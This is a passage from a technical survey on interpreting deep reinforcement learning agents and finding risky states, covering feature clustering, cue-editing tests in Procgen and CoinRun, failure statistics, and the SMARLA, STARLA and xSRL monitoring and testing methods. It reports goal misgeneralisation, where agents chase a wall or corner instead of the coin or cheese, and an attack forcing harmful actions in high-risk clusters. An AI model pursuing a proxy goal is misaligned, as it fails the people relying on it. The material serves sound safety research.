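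Neither Remman and Lekkas nor Mathes and colleagues reported how their clusters of features changed with new seeds, new rollouts or a retrained agent, so we don't know whether the 42 clusters or the three would reappear. Even stable clusters may not reflect distinct groups in the features, because k-means set to two clusters will cut a long, featureless cloud of points across the middle every time. A useful comparison is to generate artificial points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real features and put them through the same steps. If the artificial points form clusters as separate and as stable as the real ones, the procedure probably produced the real ones too.

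## Finding out what each cluster responds to

The states in a stable cluster produce similar features, but the cluster label doesn't show why. A cluster of braking states, for example, might depend on a pedestrian, a painted crossing or the car's speed. If pedestrians in the recorded runs only appear on crossings, the first two explanations fit the data equally well, but they predict different behaviour when a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. To tell them apart, the analyst has to guess which cue matters and then change it.

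### Naming the behaviour

Analysts usually start by looking at examples. Examples drawn at random from many rollouts represent the cluster better than the states closest to its centre, which tend to look neater than the rest. A few seconds of video around each state also help, since a still image of a character in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Analysts should also view the nearest states outside the cluster, because a description such as "jumping near a ledge" doesn't distinguish the cluster if it fits those states just as well.

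For agents that act on images, the average of the images in a cluster gives a quick summary. Objects that appear in the same place in most of the images stay sharp, and the rest blur, so the average shows a wall at the edge of the screen much better than an enemy that could be anywhere. If every image has the same floor, the floor will stand out in every cluster's average, so it helps to subtract the average over all states first.

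People can find a story for almost any set of pictures, so the description needs a test. The analyst can take 50 states from the cluster and 50 from elsewhere, all from rollouts in the test set, and ask someone who hasn't seen the clusters to use the description to decide which states belong. Someone who guesses would get about 50 right and has a 3% chance of getting 60 or more. But even a perfect score only shows that the description fits the members. For example, "approaching the crossing" could pass even if the network is responding to the pedestrian instead.

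### Clusters built into the agent

In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) used clusters to name agents' behaviours and then to identify suspected weaknesses. They trained the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates each level, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

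Instead of clustering a finished agent's features, Zhang and colleagues added two parts to the network and trained them along with the policy. The first part maps the features h(s) of each state to a point y on a plane. The second is a *codebook* of eight points on that plane, e₁ to e₈. Each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest codebook entry, as in k-means. The network then combines the entry with the ordinary features and uses both to choose an action. In outline, the training loss is a sum,

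L = L_PPO + λ₁ L_map + λ₂ L_code,

where L_map penalises the map for placing states with similar features far apart. The usual loss for a codebook, with eₖ as the nearest entry, is

L_code = ‖sg(y) − eₖ‖² + β‖y − sg(eₖ)‖²,

where sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed in that term. The first term moves the codebook entry towards the states assigned to it, and the second moves the states towards the entry. Early in training the clusters are close to arbitrary, so a control factor keeps their influence on the policy small at first and raises it as learning progresses.

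Agents with the additions scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents, and changing the number of codebook entries did not lower their scores. Unlike clusters in t-SNE maps, the clusters also stayed in place when Zhang and colleagues halved the number of states or changed the random seed. Part of this stability comes from the design, since the map is a fixed function of the features after training and removing half the states can't move the others. This stability doesn't show that a retrained agent would have the same clusters.

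In *Ninja*, a character jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the end of the level. One cluster contained small jumps and another contained the moment the character touches the mushroom. The same clusters recurred across three episodes. Fifteen people rated on a five-point scale whether the states in a cluster showed the same skill, whether they matched the description, and whether the clusters helped explain the agent's decisions. The average ratings were between about 4.1 and 4.5. Frames from the same part of a game often look like one skill however someone groups them, which could raise the scores. Ratings of clusters made from the raw images, or of clusters with their descriptions swapped, would show how much of the score comes from the agent's features. Raters also can't tell whether the agent uses the cue in the description.

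The findings about risk came from examining the states in the map more closely. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the *Ninja* agent's approach to the goal depended on the wall at the right-hand end of the level rather than on the mushroom. They also found an agent that paced back and forth. Someone who watched enough recordings would probably notice the pacing, although a cluster saves time by collecting the examples in one place. The finding about the wall is more useful, because an agent heading for the wall looks the same in ordinary levels as one heading for the mushroom.

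It is less clear how well the method would work on an agent that someone else has already trained. The second term of the codebook loss pulls states into clusters even if the features had none before. Suppose the states lie evenly along a line from 0 to 8, with codebook entries at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5. If each update moves every state a tenth of the way to its nearest entry and nothing opposes it, 20 updates produce eight clusters about 0.12 wide, with gaps of about 0.88 between them. In the real agent, the other losses counteract this pull, but the clusters still come partly from the added training. This is consistent with the lack of clear clusters in the ordinary agent's map.

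Developers who train their own agents may not mind modifying them. Because the code feeds into the policy, the clusters are part of how the agent chooses its actions, unlike clusters that an analyst computes afterwards. But the analyst is then examining a modified agent, whose weaknesses may differ from the original's. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that weak policies produce disordered clusters. This is a problem when searching for risk, because the agents with the most faults may be the hardest to interpret.

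### Changing the cue

To test whether a cluster depends on a cue, the analyst changes only that cue in a recorded state and runs the network again. The analyst then measures whether the state changes cluster, whether the agent's action changes, and whether the rollout ends differently. Any of these can change without the others.

A single edited state is weak evidence, so the analyst should repeat the edit on many states from different rollouts and compare it with a control edit of similar size. Suppose painting over the wall moves 70 of 100 states out of their cluster, and painting over an equally large patch of background moves 10. The wall then accounts for about 60 of the 70 moves. If painting over the background moved 65, the network would mostly be reacting to the paint. The analyst can also add a wall to states outside the cluster. This tests whether a wall is enough to bring a state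 into the cluster, while removing one only tests whether states already in the cluster need it to stay there.

For the action, it is better to compare the whole distribution than the most likely choice. A common measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability,

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|,

where π(a | x) is the probability of action a for the original image x, and x′ is the edited image. If the probabilities of moving right, jumping and waiting change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, D is 0.5. It is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the two distributions have no action in common.

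To see how a change affects the outcome, the analyst has to make it in the environment itself. If the analyst paints over a wall in one frame, the wall is back in the next. Moving the wall in the simulator and letting the agent play on avoids this problem. It also avoids the smudges and impossible scenes that image editing can produce, which the network has never processed. If the agent has a memory, the change has to be in place from the start of the rollout.

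Zhang and colleagues edited a state in *Jumper*, a game in which a rabbit searches for a carrot. They removed the visible carrot from the image, and the state stayed in the same cluster. This suggests that the carrot did not determine the cluster, which would be worrying if the cluster's description were "going for the carrot".

But there are other explanations. *Jumper* displays a compass that points to the carrot, so the network may still have information about the carrot's position after the carrot is removed. There are also only eight clusters, so a state close to a codebook entry can move a long way without changing cluster. The policy receives the ordinary features as well as the code, so its action may change even when the cluster doesn't. Reporting how far the state moved and how much the action probabilities changed would help settle this. The test covers one edited image and measures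 only cluster membership, so it doesn't show that the agent would fail to find a carrot.

The wall in *Ninja* would make a better test, because the hypothesis can be checked against outcomes. If the agent heads for the wall, moving the mushroom away from the wall should make the agent miss the mushroom. Researchers have run almost the same test in *CoinRun*, another Procgen game.

### Tracing features to the value estimate

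In *CoinRun*, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only reward, and touching any obstacle kills the character. A level also ends after 1,000 steps.

In 2020, researchers looked for the cues that a *CoinRun* agent responds to, without clustering its states. They trained a PPO agent for about two billion steps and studied the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image patch by patch. They found directions in that layer's feature space that corresponded to separate objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies, whereas clusters of whole states describe situations, such as approaching the end of a level.

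They found these directions by asking how much each activation contributed to the agent's value estimate, which in *CoinRun* is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level. Let F(a) be the value estimate as a function of the layer's activations a. The contribution of activation i is

Cᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (ta) dt,

which adds up the effect of that activation as all of them rise together from zero to their actual values. The contributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). If the value estimate were simply a coin activation multiplied by a wall activation, for example, each would get half of the credit. The researchers then reduced the contributions to a few main directions and looked at the image patches that activated each one most strongly.

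Knowing what each cluster responds to explained some of the agent's individual mistakes. The agent failed in about one level in 200. In one of these failures, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid it. The agent had no memory, so it couldn't allow for a buzzsaw that was out of sight. In another run, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin.

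The researchers then tested their interpretation by editing the network. For a direction v that seemed to detect buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

in place of a, which removes the part of the activations that lies along v. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had killed it:

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
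|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is much stronger evidence than the carrot test. The kind of failure predicted by the interpretation became about 30 times as common, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. In the last row, the agent died far more often when the buzzsaws were invisible than when the direction was removed, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides this direction. An analyst who removed one direction and saw only a modest effect could wrongly conclude that the agent barely responds to the object.

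Agents trained on more levels completed more new levels and had more directions that researchers judged interpretable. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Their value estimates rose smoothly towards the end of each level, which suggests that they had memorised how long the levels took, and their directions responded to irrelevant background objects. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of these agents' directions interpretable, compared with 4% to 53% for the agents trained on 100 levels. The researchers called these results illustrative because the judgements were subjective and the raters could partly guess which agent they were rating.

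Varying the layout did not separate every pair of cues, though. The researchers pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the estimates would be the same on every ordinary level.

### The moved coin

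A *shortcut* is a cue that predicted success in training and that the agent follows instead of the thing that matters. In ordinary *CoinRun*, an agent that always goes to the right-hand end collects the coin, so the shortcut does not hurt its performance. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated the coin from the right-hand end. They use *goal misgeneralisation* for cases in which an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

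Researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A test that measured only whether the agent survived or reached the end would have missed this failure.

The same team applied the 2020 tracing tools to levels with a moved coin. On ordinary levels, the coin had appeared to raise the value estimate. It generally did not do so once moved, and no single direction detected coins regardless of their surroundings. In one rollout, the value estimate rose far more as the agent neared the right-hand wall than as it neared the coin. The team also tested the network that the 2020 researchers had published, and it ignored the moved coin too. The earlier analysis had correctly found a coin detector, but it had used only levels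 where the coin was next to the wall, and its findings did not carry over to levels where the coin was elsewhere.

Clusters would have the same limitation. If every recorded state near the coin is also near the wall, the analyst can't tell from those recordings alone which cue matters to the agent, whatever layer or clustering algorithm they choose. Average images would show both objects, and human raters would probably agree that the cluster shows the agent going for the coin. The analyst needs states in which the agent is near only one of the two objects, and has to suspect that the wall matters in order to create them.

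Such examples also help during training. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. Random coins in 2% of the training levels cut the frequency of this failure to about a third, although more runs then ended with the agent dead or stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

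Similar failures occurred in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow gem. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star, so it had learned to follow colour. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake. The analyst therefore has to decide which cue the agent should follow before testing for a shortcut.

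The problem in the game CoinRun is harder to measure than it looks in the videos, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin. The agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may just reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck.

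*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a more direct comparison by counting how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so they did not ignore it completely. An analyst who suspects a shortcut in a cluster can similarly run the agent through the same levels with the object visible and invisible, and compare how often it reaches the object's position.

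## Measuring which clusters lead to failure

To find the dangerous clusters, the analyst has to count how often each cluster's states lead to failure. Knowing which cue a cluster depends on isn't enough, because an agent may follow the wrong cue without harm in one cluster and fail regularly in another where it attends to the right one. The recorded table already shows how each rollout ended and when any failure happened, so the first count needs no new data.

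### Attaching outcomes to clusters

Suppose an analyst records N = 2,000 rollouts, of which F = 100 fail. Of the n = 80 rollouts that visit cluster C at least once, f = 24 fail.

| Quantity | Formula | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster failure rate | f/n | 24/80 = 30% |
| Ratio to the overall rate | (f/n)/(F/N) | 30%/5% = 6 |
| Share of all failures covered | f/F | 24/100 = 24% |
| Time from first visit to failure | failure step − first step in C | 24 values, one per failed rollout |

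Any of these measures can mislead on its own. If every rollout starts in the same cluster, that cluster covers 100% of the failures long before they happen, but its ratio is 1, so visiting it doesn't help predict failure. If only two rollouts visit a cluster and both fail, its failure rate is 100%, but it covers only 2% of the failures. The clusters' shares of the failures also add up to more than 100%, because a failed rollout usually passes through several clusters. In the example, 76 of the failed rollouts never visit C, so an agent fixed perfectly in C and unchanged elsewhere would still fail in 3.8% of rollouts.

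The analyst should count rollouts, not time steps. Suppose 30% of the rollouts that enter cluster C fail, and the agent gets stuck there for 200 steps in each rollout that fails but crosses it in 10 steps in each rollout that succeeds. About 90% of the steps recorded in C then come from failures, so counting steps would greatly overstate the failure rate.

A high rate doesn't show that anything about C causes the failures. Rollouts in heavy rain might be more likely both to visit C and to end in a crash, in which case retraining the agent on the states in C would do little good. The analyst can change the suspected cue in the simulator to find the cause.

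### How far to trust a rate

With only 80 rollouts, C's true failure rate could be some way from 30%. A standard range for a proportion is the *Wilson interval*,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For C it runs from about 21% to 41%, so even the lower end is four times the overall rate. The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent, so identical ones should count only once.

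A cluster with no observed failures needs the same caution. If its true failure rate is q, the probability that 30 rollouts all succeed is (1 − q)³⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 9.5%. Thirty successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate almost twice the average. The analyst would need 59 rollouts without a failure to bring this one-sided 95% upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

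Testing many clusters can also produce false positives. If an analyst tests 40 clusters at the 5% level and all of them have the average failure rate, about two will appear significant by chance. Small clusters are the easiest to misread. If 3 of the 10 rollouts through a cluster fail, its rate is also 30% and its ratio is also 6. A cluster of that size with a true rate of 5% has three or more failures only 1.2% of the time, but among 40 such independent clusters, the chance that at least one does is 37%. By contrast, the chance of 24 or more failures in 80 rollouts at a true rate of 5% is below one in a billion, so C's failure rate would remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of tests.

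The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of clusters, giving 0.125% for each of the 40. This keeps false discoveries rare but doesn't correct the estimated failure rates. Clusters at the top of the list are partly there through bad luck, so their rates tend to fall when someone measures them again. Trying several clustering methods and keeping the one with the most striking clusters makes the overestimate worse. The analyst should therefore freeze the clusters, label fresh rollouts with them and compute the rates again. Only 4% of rollouts visit C, so 500 fresh rollouts would include about 20 visits and, if the rate holds, about six failures.

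### Clusters that come too late

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Suppose one cluster contains states in which a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and the road is too narrow to swerve. The car enters this cluster most of a second before the collision, but by then no controller could prevent it, so the cluster's failure rate is 100%. A cluster in which the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the agent has not begun to brake is much more useful, even if its failure rate is only 30%, because the car can still stop in time.

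Failure rates often rise as a rollout approaches failure and the time left to respond runs out. Ranking clusters by failure rate alone therefore tends to favour those where failure can no longer be prevented. The average time from first visit to failure doesn't show whether there is still time to respond, because the time needed depends on the remedy; a person taking over the wheel, for example, needs longer than an automatic brake.

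If the simulator can restart from a stored state, the analyst can test whether the failures were still avoidable when the agent first entered C. For each of the 24 failures, the simulator returns to that point and a cautious backup controller takes over from the agent. If the backup avoids 18 of the 24, a warning in C would be worth having. If it avoids only one, most of the failures were already unavoidable by then, at least for that controller. A better controller might avoid more, so the count is a lower limit on how many failures were still avoidable.

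### An alarm based on value estimates

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, used groups of states to predict failures while the agent is running. They did not use hidden features. They grouped states by the network's outputs, the Q-values, rounding each one up to a multiple of a chosen width d. Two states s and s′ fall in the same *bucket* if

⌈Q(s, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s′, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

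where ⌈ ⌉ stands for rounding up to a whole number. With d = 5, for example, a Mountain Car state with Q-values of −31, −33 and −29 gets the label (−6, −6, −5). So does a state with −34, −32 and −26. A state with −31, −33 and −30.1 is closer to the original but gets the label (−6, −6, −6), because one value falls on the other side of a boundary.

Each rollout then becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which buckets the agent visited. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a *random forest* on these lists to predict whether a rollout would fail. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It can detect combinations that separate failure rates for each cluster would miss, such as two buckets that are dangerous only when a rollout visits both.

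When the agent runs, SMARLA updates the list at every step and calculates a new failure probability. It raises an alarm when

p̄ + 1.96σ/√m > 50%,

where p̄ is the average prediction of the m trees and σ is their standard deviation. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat the left-hand side as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. But the interval narrows as m grows, even if the extra trees learn from the same rollouts, so it measures how precisely the forest's average is known, not how close that average is to the true chance of failure.

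They tested SMARLA on DQN agents in three simulated tasks. In *Cart-Pole*, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and a rollout failed if the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track. In a modified Mountain Car, it failed if the car crossed the left edge. In *Highway Driving*, the agent drives on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps, and any collision was a failure. Each test used 1,000 new rollouts:

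| Task | Training rollouts (failures) | Buckets | Failures predicted in test | False alarms in safe test rollouts | Average steps from alarm to failure (shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 2,200 (215) | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 104.5 (67) |
| Mountain Car | 2,200 (279) | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 74 (57) |
| Highway Driving | 4,000 (222) | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 3 (1) |

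In the first two rows, SMARLA predicted every failure well in advance, and in Cart-Pole only one alarm in ten was false. A stricter rule, which raises an alarm only once the lower end of the interval passes 50%, removed all the false alarms in Cart-Pole. It still gave an average warning of 83 steps there, although the shortest fell to eight.

The results for Highway Driving are much weaker. At least 46 of the 105 alarms (44%) were false, because there were only 59 collisions. Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall of 96% to 97%, but these averages weight safe and failed rollouts by how many there were of each. As 94% of the test rollouts were safe, an alarm that never went off would have a weighted recall of 94%. When both kinds of rollout count equally, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85% by step 15. Recording how often the agent visited each bucket,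 instead of only whether it did, raised this score to 92% by step 20 but increased false alarms to 67.

The tasks' predictability may explain part of the difference between them. In Mountain Car, nothing is random after the start, so the starting state determines whether the car will cross the left edge. The same is true of the standard Cart-Pole. Predicting failure early in these tasks means recognising which path the agent is on, while on the highway the outcome also depends on other vehicles, some too far away for the agent to observe. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that the Highway Driving buckets may contain too little information.

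Each test rollout continued after the alarm to show how it would end. This shows how much time was left before a failure, but not whether anything could have prevented it. On the highway, three steps might be enough to brake in some cases but not in others.

It is also unclear how much the Q-values contributed. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that monitoring the environment's state directly would involve more numbers and a heavier model. That may be true of the highway task, which has 15 state variables and five actions. But a Mountain Car state has only two numbers, position and velocity, compared with three Q-values, so a forest trained on the state would be an easy and informative comparison.

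Each test consisted of more random rollouts of the same agent in the same environment, without changes such as a weaker engine, heavier pole or more aggressive traffic. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared alarm rules and thresholds on the same 1,000 rollouts that they used to report performance, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new rollouts. SMARLA's results are good evidence that failures can be concentrated in groups of states, but they don't show whether those groups remain dangerous when conditions change.

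The alarm's treatment of new buckets is a particular weakness when conditions change. When the agent enters a bucket that did not occur in training, the alarm can either stop the rollout or ignore the bucket. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such buckets because their rollouts contained few of them and the predictions remained accurate. If the environment changes, though, new buckets might be the main sign that something is wrong. A rollout that spent all its time in them would produce a list of zeros, and the forest would give it the same probability as a rollout that had not yet begun.

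The forest also learns from complete rollouts, where a zero means the agent never visited a bucket, but in operation a zero may mean it hasn't visited the bucket yet. In one version, which used visit counts and very wide buckets on the highway, this caused the predicted probability of failure to start above 50% even in safe rollouts and fall only as they went on. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore ruled out bucket widths that had this effect.

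### Searching for failures before deployment

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) had already used the same buckets to look for failed rollouts. Its testing method, STARLA, uses a *genetic algorithm*, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates.

The candidates here are rollouts. STARLA combines two rollouts by finding a state in each that falls in the same bucket and swapping everything after those states. This assumes that the agent would continue in much the same way from either state. STARLA alters a single rollout by changing one state slightly, for instance by tilting the pole, and running the agent from there. It favours rollouts with a low reward, rollouts that a random forest predicts are likely to fail, and rollouts in which the agent rates its chosen actions only slightly above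 the alternatives.

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the search 20 times on each of two DQN agents, with at most 10 generations per run. They compared it with random testing that used the same number of simulated rollouts. The larger number in each task includes the 1,500 random rollouts that the search starts from.

| Task | Rollouts | Average failures with STARLA | Average failures with random testing | Gain |
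|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, and failures were already very common under random testing. The Cart-Pole agent failed in a third of its random rollouts, so even a perfect search could only have tripled the count. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the high failure rate to standard reward functions that don't discourage the failures they were looking for, and they expect real agents to fail much less often. It is hard to tell how well STARLA would work on such agents, because there would be more room to improve on random testing but fewer failures for the random forest to learn from. Uesato and colleagues dealt with the shortage of failures in their humanoid experiment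 by training their predictor on weaker versions of the agent.

The count may also make STARLA look better than it is. The tester replays the combined rollouts in the simulator only after the search ends, and discards those that the agent can't reproduce. If the agent chooses a different action during a replay, the tester feeds it the stored state in place of the simulator's state and keeps the rollout if this restores the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because real sensors are imperfect and the two states were usually similar. In Cart-Pole, 94% of these pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25, but that allows an angle of up to 41° between the two states, and cosine distance ignores their magnitude. Some of the failures might therefore require a sensor error that the random tests did not include. The comparison also counts failed rollouts rather than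 different kinds of failure, and recombining rollouts can produce many versions of one fault.

STARLA's forest also shows how the number of buckets affects prediction. In Cart-Pole, it classified 77% of rollouts correctly with four buckets, 97% with 1,035 and 63% with 195,073. Always predicting success would have been right 65% of the time. Accuracy presumably fell with the most buckets because too few rollouts shared any one bucket. In Mountain Car, accuracy stayed at 99% from 93 buckets to 83,887. The forest sees the whole rollout, including its last states, so these figures don't measure how early the buckets can predict a failure.

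Finally, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on the failures that STARLA found and on successful random rollouts, to get rules that a person could read. Under one rule for Cart-Pole, a rollout fails if it visits buckets 12 and 23 but never bucket 5. In buckets 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge of the track and the pole leans far to the right. In bucket 5, the pole leans only slightly and the cart still has room to recover. The rule therefore describes a failure that is nearly complete. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the agent "has no choice" but to push the cart to the right and over the edge, although it could instead let the pole fall, which they don't count as a failure. A useful warning would come earlier, when the rollout is about to miss its chance to pass through bucket 5.

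The rules had a median precision of 98.75% in Cart-Pole and 96.25% in Mountain Car, on data in which half the rollouts failed. If only 5% of rollouts failed and the error rates stayed the same, precision in Mountain Car would drop to roughly 57%. The rules also depend on known buckets. When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the agents again in the same environments, the agents encountered an average of 209 new buckets in Cart-Pole, beyond the 1,035 already known, and eight in Mountain Car, beyond the 93 already known.

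### Adding a learned estimate of risk

Counting failures works poorly for clusters that few rollouts visit. An alternative is to train a separate network to estimate the risk of each state, then average its estimates over the cluster. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) did this with clusters of observed states rather than hidden features.

Later work built on *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), a method that groups the states from up to 500 recorded time steps and draws the agent's policy as a graph. Each node is a cluster, described in English with terms that the user supplies, and each arrow is an action with the probability that it leads to another cluster. McCalmon, Le and colleagues found that people given the graph interpreted the agents' policies correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. But the graph doesn't show which clusters are dangerous.

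xSRL adds two estimates to each node, one of future reward and one of future risk. The risk estimate is a Q-value with costs in place of rewards,

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c is the cost of breaking a safety rule at each later step. If a violation costs 1 and ends the rollout, and γ is 1, this is simply the probability that the rollout will fail. The average over a cluster is then a learned version of the cluster failure rate. It can draw on what the network has learned from similar states elsewhere, so it doesn't need many visits to each cluster, but its accuracy depends on the network's training.

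Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on agents that steer towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. They measured how far each cluster's average risk on the graph differed from the estimates for its individual states. In their introduction they put this error below 33.5%, but their detailed results show this for only one of five agents. For the other four it was between 43% and 63%. States within a cluster therefore often had quite different estimated risks, which the average concealed. The graph also predicted the undisturbed agent's action correctly only 63% of the time. Neither test compared the risk estimates with actual failures.

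In a more practical test, Shefin and colleagues used the graph to choose where to attack the agent. They forced it to take harmful actions in the clusters with the highest estimated risk, and at a 50% attack rate its safety score fell by about 72%. Harmful actions are likely to do damage almost anywhere near an obstacle, so forcing the same number in randomly chosen states would show how much of this drop came from choosing the right clusters. The researchers then added a safeguard that hands control to a separate safety policy whenever an action's estimated risk passes a threshold. The best version kept the agent mostly safe under the same attack. The safeguard uses the risk estimate for the current state and doesn't need the clusters, which mainly help people understand where the risks are.

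It is uncertain whether adding risk estimates helps people understand an agent. In one study, 270 participants answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with a safeguard, they scored 77.4% with xSRL, which adds risk estimates, and 73.7% with CAPS. For unprotected agents under attack, where understanding the danger mattered most, they scored 60.4% with either.

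### What hidden features would have to add

SMARLA, STARLA and xSRL all link groups of states to failure without grouping hidden features, so clusters of hidden features need to beat them. These clusters could do better because the last hidden layer, which produces the Q-values, contains all the information in SMARLA's buckets and usually more. Two states with the same Q-values can have different features, perhaps because one is difficult and the other is merely far from the goal. However, a clustering algorithm may ignore the difference between safe and dangerous states if it accounts for little of the variation in the features.

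It is harder for clusters of hidden features to outperform clusters of observed states. If an agent has no memory, its hidden features can't contain any information about the situation that its current observation lacks. At best, they arrange that information more conveniently, which could help when failures are scarce because an analyst could learn which states are dangerous from fewer examples. Hidden features have the clearest potential advantage over single observations when the agent has a memory, because they can then also reflect earlier events, such as a pedestrian who has since disappeared behind a parked van.

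One way to test whether hidden features add information is to use them to divide groups of rollouts with similar observations. Suppose 200 rollouts visit a group of similar observations and 20 fail. If clusters of hidden features divide these rollouts into two sets of 100, with 18 failures in one and 2 in the other, they show a difference in risk that was not obvious from the observations alone. A split of 11 and 9 failures would add nothing. The difference has to hold on new rollouts and be larger than the one produced by dividing the observations just as finely. The comparison should also cover how early each division separates the failures and how well it does so under changed conditions.

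An evaluation should also compare clusters of hidden features with a risk network that takes the same features as input and estimates the risk of each state separately. The network may well predict failures better, because states in the same cluster share one estimate even when their risks differ. The clusters would then be worth using only if they gave people a manageable list of situations to examine and test.

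Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained features more directly to separate safe and dangerous states. In small grid worlds where an agent must cross lava, they labelled a state unsafe if a single action could lead into the lava. They trained a separate network to place states with the same label close together and states with different labels far apart. During the agent's training, a state close to stored unsafe states triggered an extra check on the next action. Doan and colleagues used this method to make exploration safer, not to examine a finished agent, and it requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe. An ordinary agent trains only to increase its reward, so its features will separate dangerous states from safe ones only as far as the difference affects that reward. In Cart-Pole and Mountain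 Car, the standard rewards did little to discourage the failures that the testers cared about.

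## Scoring states that lie far from every known cluster

Cluster failure rates cover only situations like those in the recordings. When conditions change, the agent may enter states that fit none of the clusters, like the new buckets that SMARLA's alarm ignored. An *unfamiliarity score* measures how far a state's internal features lie from those recorded in ordinary operation. Analysts can compute it without examples of failure, which is useful when failures are rare.

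### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

Straight-line distance to the nearest cluster centre treats all directions alike, although most clusters are wider in some directions than in others. Suppose a two-dimensional cluster has its centre at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically and no correlation between the two. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre by ruler, but the first is three standard deviations out and the second only one. *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

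d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the cluster's centre and Σ its covariance matrix. Here Σ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so the distances are √(9/1) = 3 and √(9/9) = 1. With several clusters, the score is the distance to the nearest one, using each cluster's own μ and Σ. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the same formula to a robot's camera images and pose. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking.

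What counts as a large distance depends on the number of dimensions. In a bell-shaped cluster with two dimensions, only 1% of points lie more than about 3.0 standard deviations from the centre. With 64 dimensions, a typical point is about 8 standard deviations from the centre, and 1% of points lie more than about 9.7 away.

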